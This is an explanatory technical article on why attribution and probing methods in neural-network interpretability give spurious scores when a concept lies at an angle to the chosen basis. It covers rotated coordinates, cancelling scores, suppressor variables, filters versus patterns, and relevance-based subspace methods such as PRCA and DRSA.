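# Spurious attributions when a concept is not aligned with the basis used to interpret a neural network

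## What a basis is, and what attribution and probing do with it

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks work in terms people can understand. Most of its methods divide a network's internal activity into parts and give each part an attribution, a score for its contribution to an output. An attribution can be spurious, meaning that a part gets a substantial score even though it does not carry the concept under study or the network does not use it. This often happens because the concept does not match the parts. The network may represent the concept well, but along a direction that differs from all the directions the researcher used to divide the activity.

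Suppose a researcher wants to know which internal units make a language model call a film review positive. She scores every unit in one layer and finds several hundred with a share of the total, none above two per cent. She can't tell from these scores whether the model uses several hundred features, such as particular words of praise, an exclamation mark and the name of a popular director, or only one, positivity, which her units are the wrong coordinates to describe.

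Researchers have looked for sentiment both in single neurons and in directions. In 2017 Radford and colleagues identified a "sentiment neuron" in an LSTM, an older type of network than the transformer. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), later analysis suggested that emotional content was spread over many neurons. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. They computed it in five ways, from a difference of averages between positive and negative adjectives to a search by optimisation. In the first layer of GPT-2, the five results had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), against at most 0.02 with a random direction. None was concentrated in a few units.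 Removing the sentiment direction from a model's activity eliminated 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. Some accuracy survived, so one direction doesn't account for all of it, but sentiment here is much closer to a single feature that isn't aligned with individual units than to hundreds of separate features.

### Vectors, bases and concept directions

For one input, one layer of a network computes a list of d numbers, its activation vector, which is a point in d-dimensional space. A basis is the set of directions used as axes for that space, and each of these directions is a coordinate. Changing the basis changes the numbers in the list but not the point. The obvious basis has one axis for each number the layer computes. Another consists of the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a collection of activation vectors varies most. Unlike a basis,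 a dictionary usually has more directions than the space has dimensions, and it approximates each activation vector by combining a few of them. The word "basis" often covers dictionaries too.

A concept direction is the direction in which activation vectors move when the concept enters the input and all else stays fixed. Natural text rarely meets the last condition; good and bad reviews, for example, also differ in topic and wording. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, came close to meeting it with matched texts about 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four kinds of reader. They subtracted the activation vector of the bad version from that of the good one. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average differences for unseen events closely matched the direction from the training events, with a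 median cosine similarity of 0.953 to 0.975. But this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of an individual difference, and the remainder still contained information about tone and reader. A concept direction is therefore best thought of as an average of differences that vary considerably from pair to pair.

### Favoured bases and superposition

There is sometimes reason to expect a concept to line up with a neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis privileged if something in the network's design makes its directions special. This is usually a function that acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1,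 −1). ReLU therefore treats the neuron axes differently from all others, and training may then push concepts towards them.

Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on small networks trained to reproduce images, using activation functions he designed to act along axes other than the neurons. After training, the activation vectors clustered around the new axes and showed no alignment with the neurons. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the clustering, at least in networks of that size.

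The choice of basis also matters in large models. A transformer, the standard design for language models, contains MLP blocks, each of which expands the activation vector into a longer one, applies a function to each neuron, and compresses the result with a matrix. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that preserves subject-verb agreement ("the parents are", "the parent is") when every other unit is fixed at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were the neurons before the compressing matrix than when they were the coordinates after it, although only one matrix multiplication separates the two. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the gap. When they replaced their first method for scoring units with a better one, about 200 neurons preserved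 nearly all of the behaviour, about as few as with a learned dictionary.

A transformer has no such favoured axes between its blocks. Each block uses matrices to take its input from the residual stream, a running sum of the earlier blocks' outputs, and to add its own output to that sum. Rotating the whole stream, and the matrices to match, would give exactly the same model in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that if the model's choice of axes is arbitrary, a concept should spread over the coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its magnitude in each of the d coordinates. For a stream of 1,280 dimensions, that is about 3% per coordinate. A researcher who scores residual-stream coordinates for positivity should therefore expect many small scores even if the model has a single sentiment direction.

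The same authors found that real models depart from this picture. In a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. These were not necessary for good performance, since versions trained with a random rotation between the stream and the blocks performed just as well. The authors suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the LessWrong forum, explains that plain gradient descent yields the same model whether or not the parameters are rotated beforehand, while Adam does not. In any case, the presence of a few outlier coordinates is no reason to expect that a single coordinate represents sentiment.

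Even a favoured basis may be too small. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap ("feature" is the literature's usual word for a property of the input that the network represents). In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and recover them. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all five were often present. When the features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, because each active feature also produces a faint trace of its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active together and a ReLU can filter out small traces. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, no basis of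 d directions can give every concept its own coordinate, which is the main argument for dictionaries. Interference also affects the connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard it as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single outputs to an account of a whole model.

### The tools

Gradient times activation is the cheapest attribution. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a coordinate changes a little; its product with the coordinate's value estimates what the output would lose if the coordinate went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear function and can fail badly elsewhere. Let the output be the smaller of v and 1, with v = 3. The gradient is 0 and so is the score, yet setting v to zero would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the gradient along the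 way from a reference value v′ to the actual value v:

score = (v − v′) × average of ∂m/∂v between v′ and v,

where m is the output. With v′ = 0 the gradient is 1 on the first third of the way and 0 afterwards, and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. In practice one samples a few points along the way (Arora and colleagues used ten), at some cost in precision.

Ablation sets a coordinate to zero, or to its mean over a dataset, and measures the change in the output. Setting it to zero is simpler but can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Ablation can also remove a direction, by subtracting from each activation vector its component along that direction. The 76% loss for sentiment comes from ablating a direction.

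Activation patching needs two inputs of the same form that differ in the concept, such as "This movie was great" and "This movie was terrible". The researcher runs the network on one input, stores its internal states, and swaps one of those states into a run on the other input. If the predicted sentiment flips, the swapped state affects that prediction. Tigges and colleagues swapped only the component along a sentiment direction, in a single layer. This flipped at most 53.5% of predictions on phrases from real reviews, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

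A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from activation vectors. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. A k-sparse probe uses only k coordinates. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) choose these coordinates by training a full probe with a penalty on large weights, keeping the k coordinates with the largest weights and training again on those alone. A probe's weights don't necessarily point along the concept direction, because the best way to read out a concept depends on what else varies in the data.

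A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary. From an activation vector a it computes a longer list f, most of it zeros, and from f an approximation â of the original:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc),  â = W_dec f + b_dec.

Here σ is ReLU or a similar function, and training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's decoder direction. Training uses no labels, so people name the latents afterwards, usually from the texts on which each is most active. The name may not fit the other texts that activate the latent.

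Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation vector during a run, or fixes a latent at a chosen value. Tigges and colleagues subtracted the sentiment direction while a model continued a glowing review. As they subtracted more of it, the continuations gradually turned negative but stayed mostly coherent. Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not whether the network relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

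### What carries a concept, and what the network uses

Someone who asks for the units behind "positive" may want to know which coordinates carry the concept, or which coordinates the network uses to produce its answer. Probes and correlations give evidence about the first question. Ablation, patching and gradients give evidence about the second, as does steering, with the reservation just given. A score that is right for one question can be spurious for the other.

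In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the gap between what activates a latent in Gemma 2 and what the latent does to the output. For each latent, they listed the twenty words that its decoder direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating words that are on this list, and the output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of a listed word. One latent in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. Few latents scored high on both measures. Latents with high input scores dominate in early layers, and latents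 with high output scores dominate in late ones. Discarding latents with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective on a standard benchmark.

More recent studies have found similar results. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the latents with the strongest statistical association with a behaviour are not the best ones to steer with. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found latents that each tracked one concept cleanly but still shifted unrelated concepts when used for steering. Conversely, a model can depend heavily on a coordinate that contains no information about the concept, because it uses that coordinate to subtract a nuisance signal from another one. Researchers disagree about whether a high attribution score for such a coordinate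 is an error.

The researcher with several hundred scores may be right that each coordinate carries some sentiment and that the network uses each one. Both are true if sentiment lies at an angle to all her coordinates. Dividing one concept's attribution among several coordinates in this way is called smearing, and the error is to infer many separate concepts from the many scores. A learned dictionary does not remove the worry. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, caution that circuits in such a basis may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanism.

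There are at least eight ways in which a concept can fail to match the basis in use:

- Rotation: the concept has one direction, at an angle to the coordinates, and its score divides among them.
- Overlap with a distractor: unrelated variation mixes with the concept's signal, and a model gives weight to a coordinate without the concept in order to cancel it.
- Splitting: several latents represent one concept, each active on part of its cases.
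- Absorption: a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent has taken over its direction.
- More than one dimension: the concept fills a plane or a larger subspace, and no single direction holds it.
- A dominant direction: one direction outweighs the rest of the activity, and dictionaries from different training runs divide it differently.
- A direction trained on its effect: a search for whatever changes the output finds a direction that the network does not normally use.
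- A dictionary fitted to activations: the latents rebuild the activation vectors well, while the computation runs along other directions.

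## A single direction measured in rotated coordinates

Suppose a network does represent sentiment with one direction, and the coordinates a researcher scores lie at an angle to it. Let a be the activation vector at some layer and c the model's response, the vector of rates at which the output changes with each entry of a. Take any orthonormal basis, that is, d directions u₁, …, u_d of length 1 at right angles to one another. The value of a on coordinate k is the dot product u_k·a. By the chain rule, the output changes with that coordinate at the rate u_k·c. Gradient times activation multiplies the two numbers:

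R_k = (u_k·a)(u_k·c).

If the coordinates are the neurons themselves, this is just a_k c_k. (For directions that aren't at right angles, the vector that reads a coordinate differs from the direction the coordinate stands for, and the formula has to change.)

*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula for other attribution methods, each with its own c. For integrated gradients with a reference value of zero, c is the gradient averaged along the path from zero to the actual activations. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output's score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing the score at each neuron among that neuron's inputs. For LRP, entry j of c is the score of neuron j divided by its activation. Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a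 feature over all combinations of the other features, don't fit the formula, so the paper uses an approximation that computes the values for the neurons and then redistributes them over the new coordinates.

The sum of the scores is R₁ + … + R_d = a·c in every orthonormal basis, because a rotation leaves dot products unchanged. The choice of basis affects only how the total is divided among the coordinates.

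### One direction, many shares

Let a and c both lie along a concept direction v of length 1, with a = αv and c = γv. Then R_k = αγ(u_k·v)². These terms sum to αγ, so the share of coordinate k is (u_k·v)², the squared cosine of the angle between that coordinate's axis and v. In two dimensions, with v at 30 degrees to the first axis, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. At 45 degrees, each share is 0.5.

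The effective number of coordinates puts this in one figure. It is the exponential of the entropy of the shares,

N = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k),

which equals 1 if one coordinate holds everything and n if n coordinates share equally. At 30 degrees it is 1.75, at 45 degrees 2, and in a basis that contains v it is 1. The network is the same in all three cases.

For a direction chosen at random in 1,280 dimensions, N is about 620, and the largest single share is typically around 1%. The researcher's several hundred small scores for positivity would look much like this.

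Comparing the scores across many reviews can give her a clue that they come from a single direction. If they do, each score's share of the total depends only on the angles between that direction and the axes, so the shares are the same for every review and all the scores rise and fall together. If the network instead had separate features for words of praise, exclamation marks and directors' names, the shares would vary with the text. In practice the activation vector also holds other information about the review, so even with a single direction the shares would be only roughly constant. This check still takes less work than searching for a better basis.

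Recent work uses both the total and the shares. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a method for choosing which layer of a language model to train a sparse autoencoder on. For each token, it scores a layer by the inner product of the layer's activation vector with the gradient of the next token's log-probability. This is the total, a·c, so rotating the layer's coordinates would not change the score. *CRANE* (2026), a study of language-specific neurons in multilingual models, uses LRP to score each MLP neuron and then combines the scores over the tokens of a text. These scores are shares, so they would change under rotation. MLP neurons form a privileged basis, but a language is not guaranteed to align with them.

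### Scores that cancel

The vectors a and c can point in different directions. Let the output be the first coordinate minus the second, so that c = (1, −1), and let a = (1, 1). The scores are +1 and −1. If the activation vector lies on the line through the origin and (1, 1) for every input, the output is always 0, so changes in that direction don't affect it. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns a into (1.41, 0) and c into (0, −1.41), so both scores become 0.

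The first coordinate's score of +1 is correct, because setting that coordinate to zero would lower the output from 0 to −1. But it would be a mistake to infer that the concept along (1, 1) contributes to the output. A researcher who lists only the highest scores is likely to make this mistake, because her list omits the −1 that cancels the +1.

How large can such scores get? Along any single direction, the score lies between

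(a·c − |a||c|)/2 and (a·c + |a||c|)/2,

where |a| is the length of a, and both limits are attainable. In the example they are −1 and +1, so the neuron axes happen to be the worst possible choice. When a and c are parallel, no direction can score more than the total. When they are 80 degrees apart, the best direction scores more than three times the total, and other directions have negative scores that make up the difference. Unrelated vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a large layer offers plenty of room for this. The effective number of coordinates is also undefined once some shares are negative. Taking absolute values first makes it computable, but the result is then partly a measure of cancellation.

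### Which methods depend on the basis

Scoring or ablating coordinates one at a time gives results that depend on the basis. Ablating a given direction has the same effect in any basis, because the direction stays the same when the axes change. LRP also depends on the neurons because some of its rules treat positive and negative weights differently, so the vector c reflects the neuron axes even before any rotation.

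With linear probes, it depends on the penalty. A probe with weights w and threshold term b usually minimises

Σ loss(y_i, w·a_i + b) + λ|w|²,

where y_i is the label of example i and λ sets the strength of the L2 penalty |w|², the sum of the squared weights. If the researcher rotates all the activation vectors, rotating w along with them leaves every product w·a_i and the length of w unchanged. The best probe therefore makes the same predictions as before. Its individual weights do change, so a ranking of coordinates by weight is still a fact about the basis.

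An L1 penalty, λΣ|w_k|, is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a weight vector of length 1, this sum is 1 if the vector lies along an axis, 1.41 if it lies at 45 degrees to two axes, and about 36 if it is spread evenly over 1,280 coordinates. The penalty therefore pushes the probe towards solutions that use few coordinates, whether or not the concept does. This is reasonable if there is reason to think the coordinates are meaningful, as people hope a sparse autoencoder's latents are. In a residual stream, a short list of coordinates from such a probe mostly reflects the penalty.

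Rescaling individual coordinates changes the L2 probe's predictions. If one coordinate is multiplied by 10, a tenth of the weight has the same effect at a hundredth of the penalty, so the probe relies more on that coordinate. Standardising every coordinate to the same variance, a routine step before fitting a probe, rescales them in this way, so a probe fitted afterwards depends on the basis even with an L2 penalty.

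Moving the origin has a different effect from rotating the axes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same images shifted to pixel values from −1 to 0. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b from an image x. If the shifted image is x + s, replacing b with b − w·s cancels the shift exactly, so the two networks have the same weights and predictions and differ only in their first-layer biases. The plain gradient was the same for both networks, but gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero reference each gave different heatmaps for the two.

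In the formula, a shift s adds (u_k·s)(u_k·c) to each score and changes the total to (a + s)·c, whereas a rotation preserves the total. In the cancelling example, adding 2 to the first coordinate and subtracting 2 in the next layer leaves the output at 0, but the scores change from +1 and −1 to +3 and −1.

Integrated gradients passed the test when the reference was a black image, because black shifts with the data, but failed when the shift was a chequered pattern. Kindermans and colleagues also used a drawing of a cat to compute a shift that made the cat appear as the explanation for a digit. Of the attribution methods they tried, only PatternAttribution withstood all their shifts, because it sets its reference point from the covariance of the data. They suggested normalising the data before attribution but warned that this doesn't help against every transformation. The same problem arises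 in hidden layers, where zero is also often an arbitrary point.

### Choosing the basis by relevance

If the basis decides the shares, one could pick the basis with the scores in mind. This is what Chormai and colleagues proposed. They call R_k the relevance of coordinate k, and their method has these steps:

1. Insert a virtual layer that multiplies the activation vector by Uᵀ, the transpose of an orthogonal matrix U, and then by U. Because UUᵀ is the identity, the network's output does not change.
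2. Treat the values between the two multiplications, Uᵀa, as the new coordinates, in blocks if a concept may need several dimensions.
3. Choose U so that the relevance of the blocks has a desired property.
4. Carry the relevance of each block back to the pixels separately, which gives one heatmap per block.

For the third step they offer two objectives. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the r directions with the most relevance on average:

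maximise E[(Uᵀa)·(Uᵀc)] subject to UᵀU = I,

where U now has r columns and E is the average over a set of images. The solution is the set of eigenvectors with the r largest eigenvalues of the matrix

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ].

For r = 1, the average relevance of a direction u is E[(u·a)(u·c)] = ½ uᵀΣu, which is largest among unit vectors when u is the top eigenvector of Σ. If c equals a, the method reduces to principal component analysis (PCA) without subtracting the mean. Unlike this method, PCA tends to select directions with a lot of activity even if the output doesn't respond to them.

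Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the space into several blocks. It keeps only positive relevance and pools it twice, once over images and once over blocks. The mean over images emphasises high values, so that each block specialises in images where it is highly relevant. The mean over blocks emphasises low values, so that no block takes all the relevance. This objective has no closed-form solution, so DRSA improves U in small steps from a random start, restores the right angles after each step, and keeps the best of three runs. For the class "basketball" in VGG16, an image classifier, four blocks gave separate heatmaps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

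To test PRCA, they removed patches from an image in the order of a heatmap, most relevant first, and recorded how fast the evidence for the class fell. A small area under this curve means that the heatmap found what the model needs. All test images were ones that neither the networks nor PRCA had seen in training. The results for a single direction, in four of the six settings, were:

| | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
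|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant feature map | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Largest error | ±0.30 | ±0.29 | ±0.10 | ±0.42 |

NFNet-F0 and ResNet18 are also image classifiers, and ResNet18 was trained here to recognise places. A feature map is the convolutional counterpart of a neuron, so the third row corresponds to picking the best coordinate in the original basis. PRCA beat every other single direction in all settings, though its lead over PCA on ResNet18 is well within the error. In most settings the entire layer did slightly better than PRCA's single direction, but for VGG16 with LRP, that one direction out of 512 did better than the entire layer. Chormai and colleagues attribute this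 to inhibitory signals in the layer, which hide mildly relevant features in the ordinary heatmap.

DRSA with four blocks scored 2.81 (lower is better) on VGG16 with LRP, in a version of the test that removes patches according to all four heatmaps at once. NetDissect, which groups feature maps by the labelled concepts they match, scored 3.36, and a variant of DRSA without the model's response scored 3.20. But four random blocks lowered the score from 5.97 to 4.07, so over half of the improvement came from having four heatmaps instead of one. On NFNet-F0, the variant without the model's response tied with DRSA at 1.96. The evidence that using relevance gives better blocks than using activity alone is fairly good for VGG16 and weaker elsewhere.

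### Testing a basis chosen for its scores

A basis chosen to concentrate relevance will do so, so the concentration itself proves little. With one input, the best direction scores (a·c + |a||c|)/2, which is positive even if a and c are unrelated and the total relevance, a·c, is zero. On the next input, the same direction would score zero on average. Chormai and colleagues guarded against this by using 10,000 activation vectors per class and separate test images. That is a decent number for 512 dimensions, although the 20 vectors taken from each image are hardly independent.

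Testing on new data can't reveal cancellation that occurs on every input. For example, if the model subtracts the second coordinate from the first, and the activation vectors are (t, t) with t positive and 1 on average, the matrix Σ has 2 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. PRCA then returns the first neuron axis, with an average relevance of +1, even though the model's output never changes. Subtracting the mean activation first removes the artefact here, but in any model with a constant response c, it would also reduce to zero the average relevance of directions the model does use.

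Real networks also show signs of cancellation. In VGG16 with LRP, the first PRCA direction had an average relevance of 13.63, against 11.47 for the whole layer. With Shapley values, the figures were 44.69 and 17.22. In both cases, the relevance of the remaining directions must sum to a negative number on average.

Chormai and colleagues also studied images that had been slightly perturbed so that the output stayed the same but the heatmap resembled that of an unrelated picture. When they separated the first PRCA direction from the rest of the layer, the heatmap for that direction still looked like the original. In the heatmap for the rest, the positive part looked like the unrelated picture, and the negative part looked much like the original with its sign reversed. The original evidence was therefore still present, positive in the first direction and negative in the rest. This is the most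 direct evidence for a benefit of PRCA, but it comes from a single class, and the unrelated picture reappeared when they kept more PRCA directions.

Negative relevance can be worth keeping, evidently because evidence against a class helps distinguish it from similar classes. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, used PRCA to train small networks to imitate a large one on a few classes. When they restricted a layer of ResNet18 to its leading PRCA directions, the network's accuracy on domestic cat breeds levelled off below its usual value. It recovered only once they included directions with negative eigenvalues. With only the first few directions, accuracy was high for two breeds and near zero for the others, because the leading directions favour classes that the model already separates by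 a wide margin.

Their solution adds two terms to the objective. One rewards directions with a lot of activity, the other directions to which the output responds strongly:

maximise E[(Uᵀa)·(Uᵀc)] + (1/β) E|Uᵀa|² + β E|Uᵀc|²,

where a now has its mean subtracted and β balances the terms. The objective can't go negative, and the solution is again a set of eigenvectors. About 100 directions now restored the full accuracy. As β approaches zero, the method turns into PCA.

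Their full method, SubDistill, did well. On types of truck, for example, a small network reached 89.1%, against 78.4% for the best rival method. To see how much of this gain came from PRCA, they replaced its subspace with others. With plain PCA, the same network reached 88.9%. Over six such tasks, PCA scored 0.2 to 1.6 points lower than PRCA in five and 2.0 points higher in the sixth, the cats. Random directions scored up to 3.2 points lower than PRCA. Most of these differences are about the size of the standard errors. For this purpose at least, choosing directions by relevance rather than variance makes little difference, so the advantage over the rivals must come mainly from other parts of the method.

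A better check is to change the input and measure something other than relevance, as the 2022 paper does. Earlier research had found that VGG16 recognises cartons partly by the Chinese-character watermarks on many of its training pictures. DRSA, without labels, produced four blocks for the class, one of which was identified as the watermark from its heatmaps. Pasting watermarks onto a quarter of the pictures of crates, envelopes, packets and safes, which the model tends to confuse with cartons, lowered accuracy from about 82% to 76%. This shows that the model responds to watermarks, regardless of the basis used to interpret it. Subtracting the watermark block's excess relevance from the score for "carton" raised accuracy by 3.6 points, more than doing the same with any of the other three blocks. Retraining the last layer on pictures with pasted watermarks raised it by 4.8 points, but that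 requires knowing the shortcut beforehand and being able to fake it. The watermark was already known here, so the experiment confirms that DRSA can isolate a known shortcut. The paper didn't run the harder test of whether someone looking through the blocks of an unfamiliar class would recognise an unknown one.

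## A linear model that subtracts a nuisance variable

Rotating the coordinates splits one concept's score among several of them. A coordinate that contains no information about the concept can also receive a nonzero score, even in ordinary linear regression with two inputs.

Let the first input contain a signal s plus a disturbance d, and let the second contain only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d.

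The signal and the disturbance are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to predict s. The best linear prediction from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which leaves half the variance of s unexplained. The best prediction from x₂ alone is always 0. With both inputs, the best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ equals s. A researcher who ranks the inputs by the size of their weights would conclude that both matter equally for s, although x₂ is independent of s.

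Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable. It improves the prediction by removing a distractor, here d, from another input. Wilming, Budding and colleagues give an example in their 2023 paper on explainable AI (XAI), *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. The normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A model given the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose better. A clinician who sees the large weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk.

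A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe and colleagues (2013) construct two classes whose averages differ in x₁ (1.5 against −1.5) but not in x₂, with negatively correlated noise in the two inputs. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92, and it gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. Neuroimaging researchers often treat such weights as a map of where the brain processes something, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place.

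### Filters and patterns

The remedy they propose uses the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the first example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this matrix by the weights gives

(2·1 + 1·(−1), 1·1 + 1·(−1)) = (1, 0).

This correctly describes where the signal is, since raising s by 1 changes the inputs by (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, which extracts the signal from the inputs, and the result a pattern, which describes how the signal shows up in them.

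The general relation covers a model with several outputs. Let x be the vector of inputs and ŝ = Wᵀx the vector of outputs, all with mean 0, where each column of W is a filter. The aim is to write the inputs in terms of the outputs,

x = Aŝ + ε,

with a remainder ε that is uncorrelated with ŝ. The columns of A are the patterns, and three steps determine them:

1. Multiply both sides by ŝᵀ and average over the data: E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ].
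2. The last term is zero by assumption, and E[ŝŝᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the outputs.
3. Because ŝ = Wᵀx, the left side equals E[xxᵀ]W, which is Cov(x)W.

Therefore

A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹.

If the model has one output, or several uncorrelated ones, Cov(ŝ)⁻¹ only rescales the columns. Each entry of a pattern is then easy to calculate, because it is proportional to the covariance of one input with one output. Filter and pattern point the same way if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but Haufe and colleagues say that inputs are hardly ever uncorrelated in brain recordings.

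For ordinary least squares, the covariance of an input with the model's output equals its covariance with the target, so one could compute the pattern without fitting a model. A penalty on the weights changes this. With an L2 penalty of strength 1 in the first example, the best weights are (0.4, −0.2) and the output is 0.4s + 0.2d. The covariances with the output are then 0.6 and 0.2, so the suppressor gets a non-zero entry. This entry correctly describes the output, which contains some of the distractor, but the covariance with s itself is the right measure of where s is.

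A linear probe's weight vector can differ from a concept direction because the weight vector is a filter and the concept direction is a pattern. This also applies to concept vectors in hidden layers. A researcher looking for positivity might find a large probe weight on a unit that tracks only the length of a review if length also affects the units that carry sentiment.

### Overlapping directions and dual vectors

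The same problem arises when a researcher uses dot products to measure features whose directions overlap. Suppose two features have directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and only the first feature is active, so the activation vector is a = v₁. The dot product of a and v₂ is cos 60° = 0.5, so the researcher could wrongly conclude that the second feature is half active.

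The dual vector of v₂ is (0, 1.15), the vector whose dot product is 1 with v₂ and 0 with v₁, so it gives 0 when applied to a = v₁. When there are as many independent outputs as inputs, the formula for patterns reduces to A = (W⁻¹)ᵀ, so the filters are the dual vectors of the patterns and vice versa.

In the suppressor example, the signal's pattern is (1, 0) and the distractor's pattern is (1, 1), 45 degrees apart. The dual vector of the signal's pattern is (1, −1), which is also the best weight vector. So x₂ has a nonzero weight because the filter must be perpendicular to the distractor's pattern, and the size of that weight depends on the distractor as much as on the signal.

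Dual vectors can amplify noise. At an angle θ their length is 1/sin θ, which is 1.15 at 60 degrees but 5.8 at 10 degrees, and they amplify any other noise by that factor. The best filter therefore often removes only part of the nuisance variable, to limit this amplification. If both inputs in the suppressor example also contain independent noise of variance 1, the best weights are proportional to (2, −1), though the pattern is still proportional to (1, 0). If a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, some of its directions have no dual vector. Each of these is a linear combination of other directions, so a linear readout that gives zero for all the others also gives zero for it.

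### Which methods score the suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive formulas for the scores that common attribution methods produce. In their data, x₁ is the class label, 1 or −1, plus noise, and x₂ is only noise. The noise in the two inputs has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

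w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂,

so x₂ gets a weight whenever the noise is correlated, and this weight can be arbitrarily large relative to the other.

Most of the methods they studied give x₂ a non-zero score in that case. One of them is LIME, which samples variations of an input, fits a simple linear model to the network's responses and reports that model's weights. Permutation importance shuffles the values of one input across the dataset and measures how much the error grows. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would change the decision. For the simpler example at the start, with normally distributed s and d and the model x₁ − x₂, the scores of x₂ are:

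| Method | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|
| Weight, gradient, LIME (up to a constant) | −1 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients from zero | −x₂ |
| Shapley values that treat the inputs as independent | −x₂ |
| Shapley values that use the dependence between inputs | (s − d)/4 |
| Rise in squared error after setting x₂ to zero | 1 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling x₂ | 2 |
| Counterfactual that brings the output to 0 | half of the change falls on x₂ |
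| Pattern | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 0 |

(For integrated gradients, the paper prints an expression with squared inputs, which doesn't follow from the definition when the model is linear. The score is non-zero either way.)

FIRM averages the model's output over all examples with a given value of an input and measures how much this average varies with that value. The average is 0 for every value of x₂, so FIRM gives x₂ zero importance. PatternAttribution, which was robust to the shifted images in the previous section, multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern, which gives −1 × 0 = 0 for x₂. All three successful methods relate the output to each input separately, using data in which the inputs vary together as they normally do.

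Accounting for the dependence between inputs does not by itself prevent spurious attributions, as Shapley values show. In the version that accounts for this dependence, the value of a set of inputs is the average output given those inputs. This is 0 given x₂ alone, x₁/2 given x₁ alone, and s given both. If x₂ comes first it adds nothing, but if it comes after x₁ it adds s − x₁/2 = (s − d)/2. The Shapley value averages the two cases, so x₂ gets credit for what it adds in combination with x₁, which is how a suppressor contributes.

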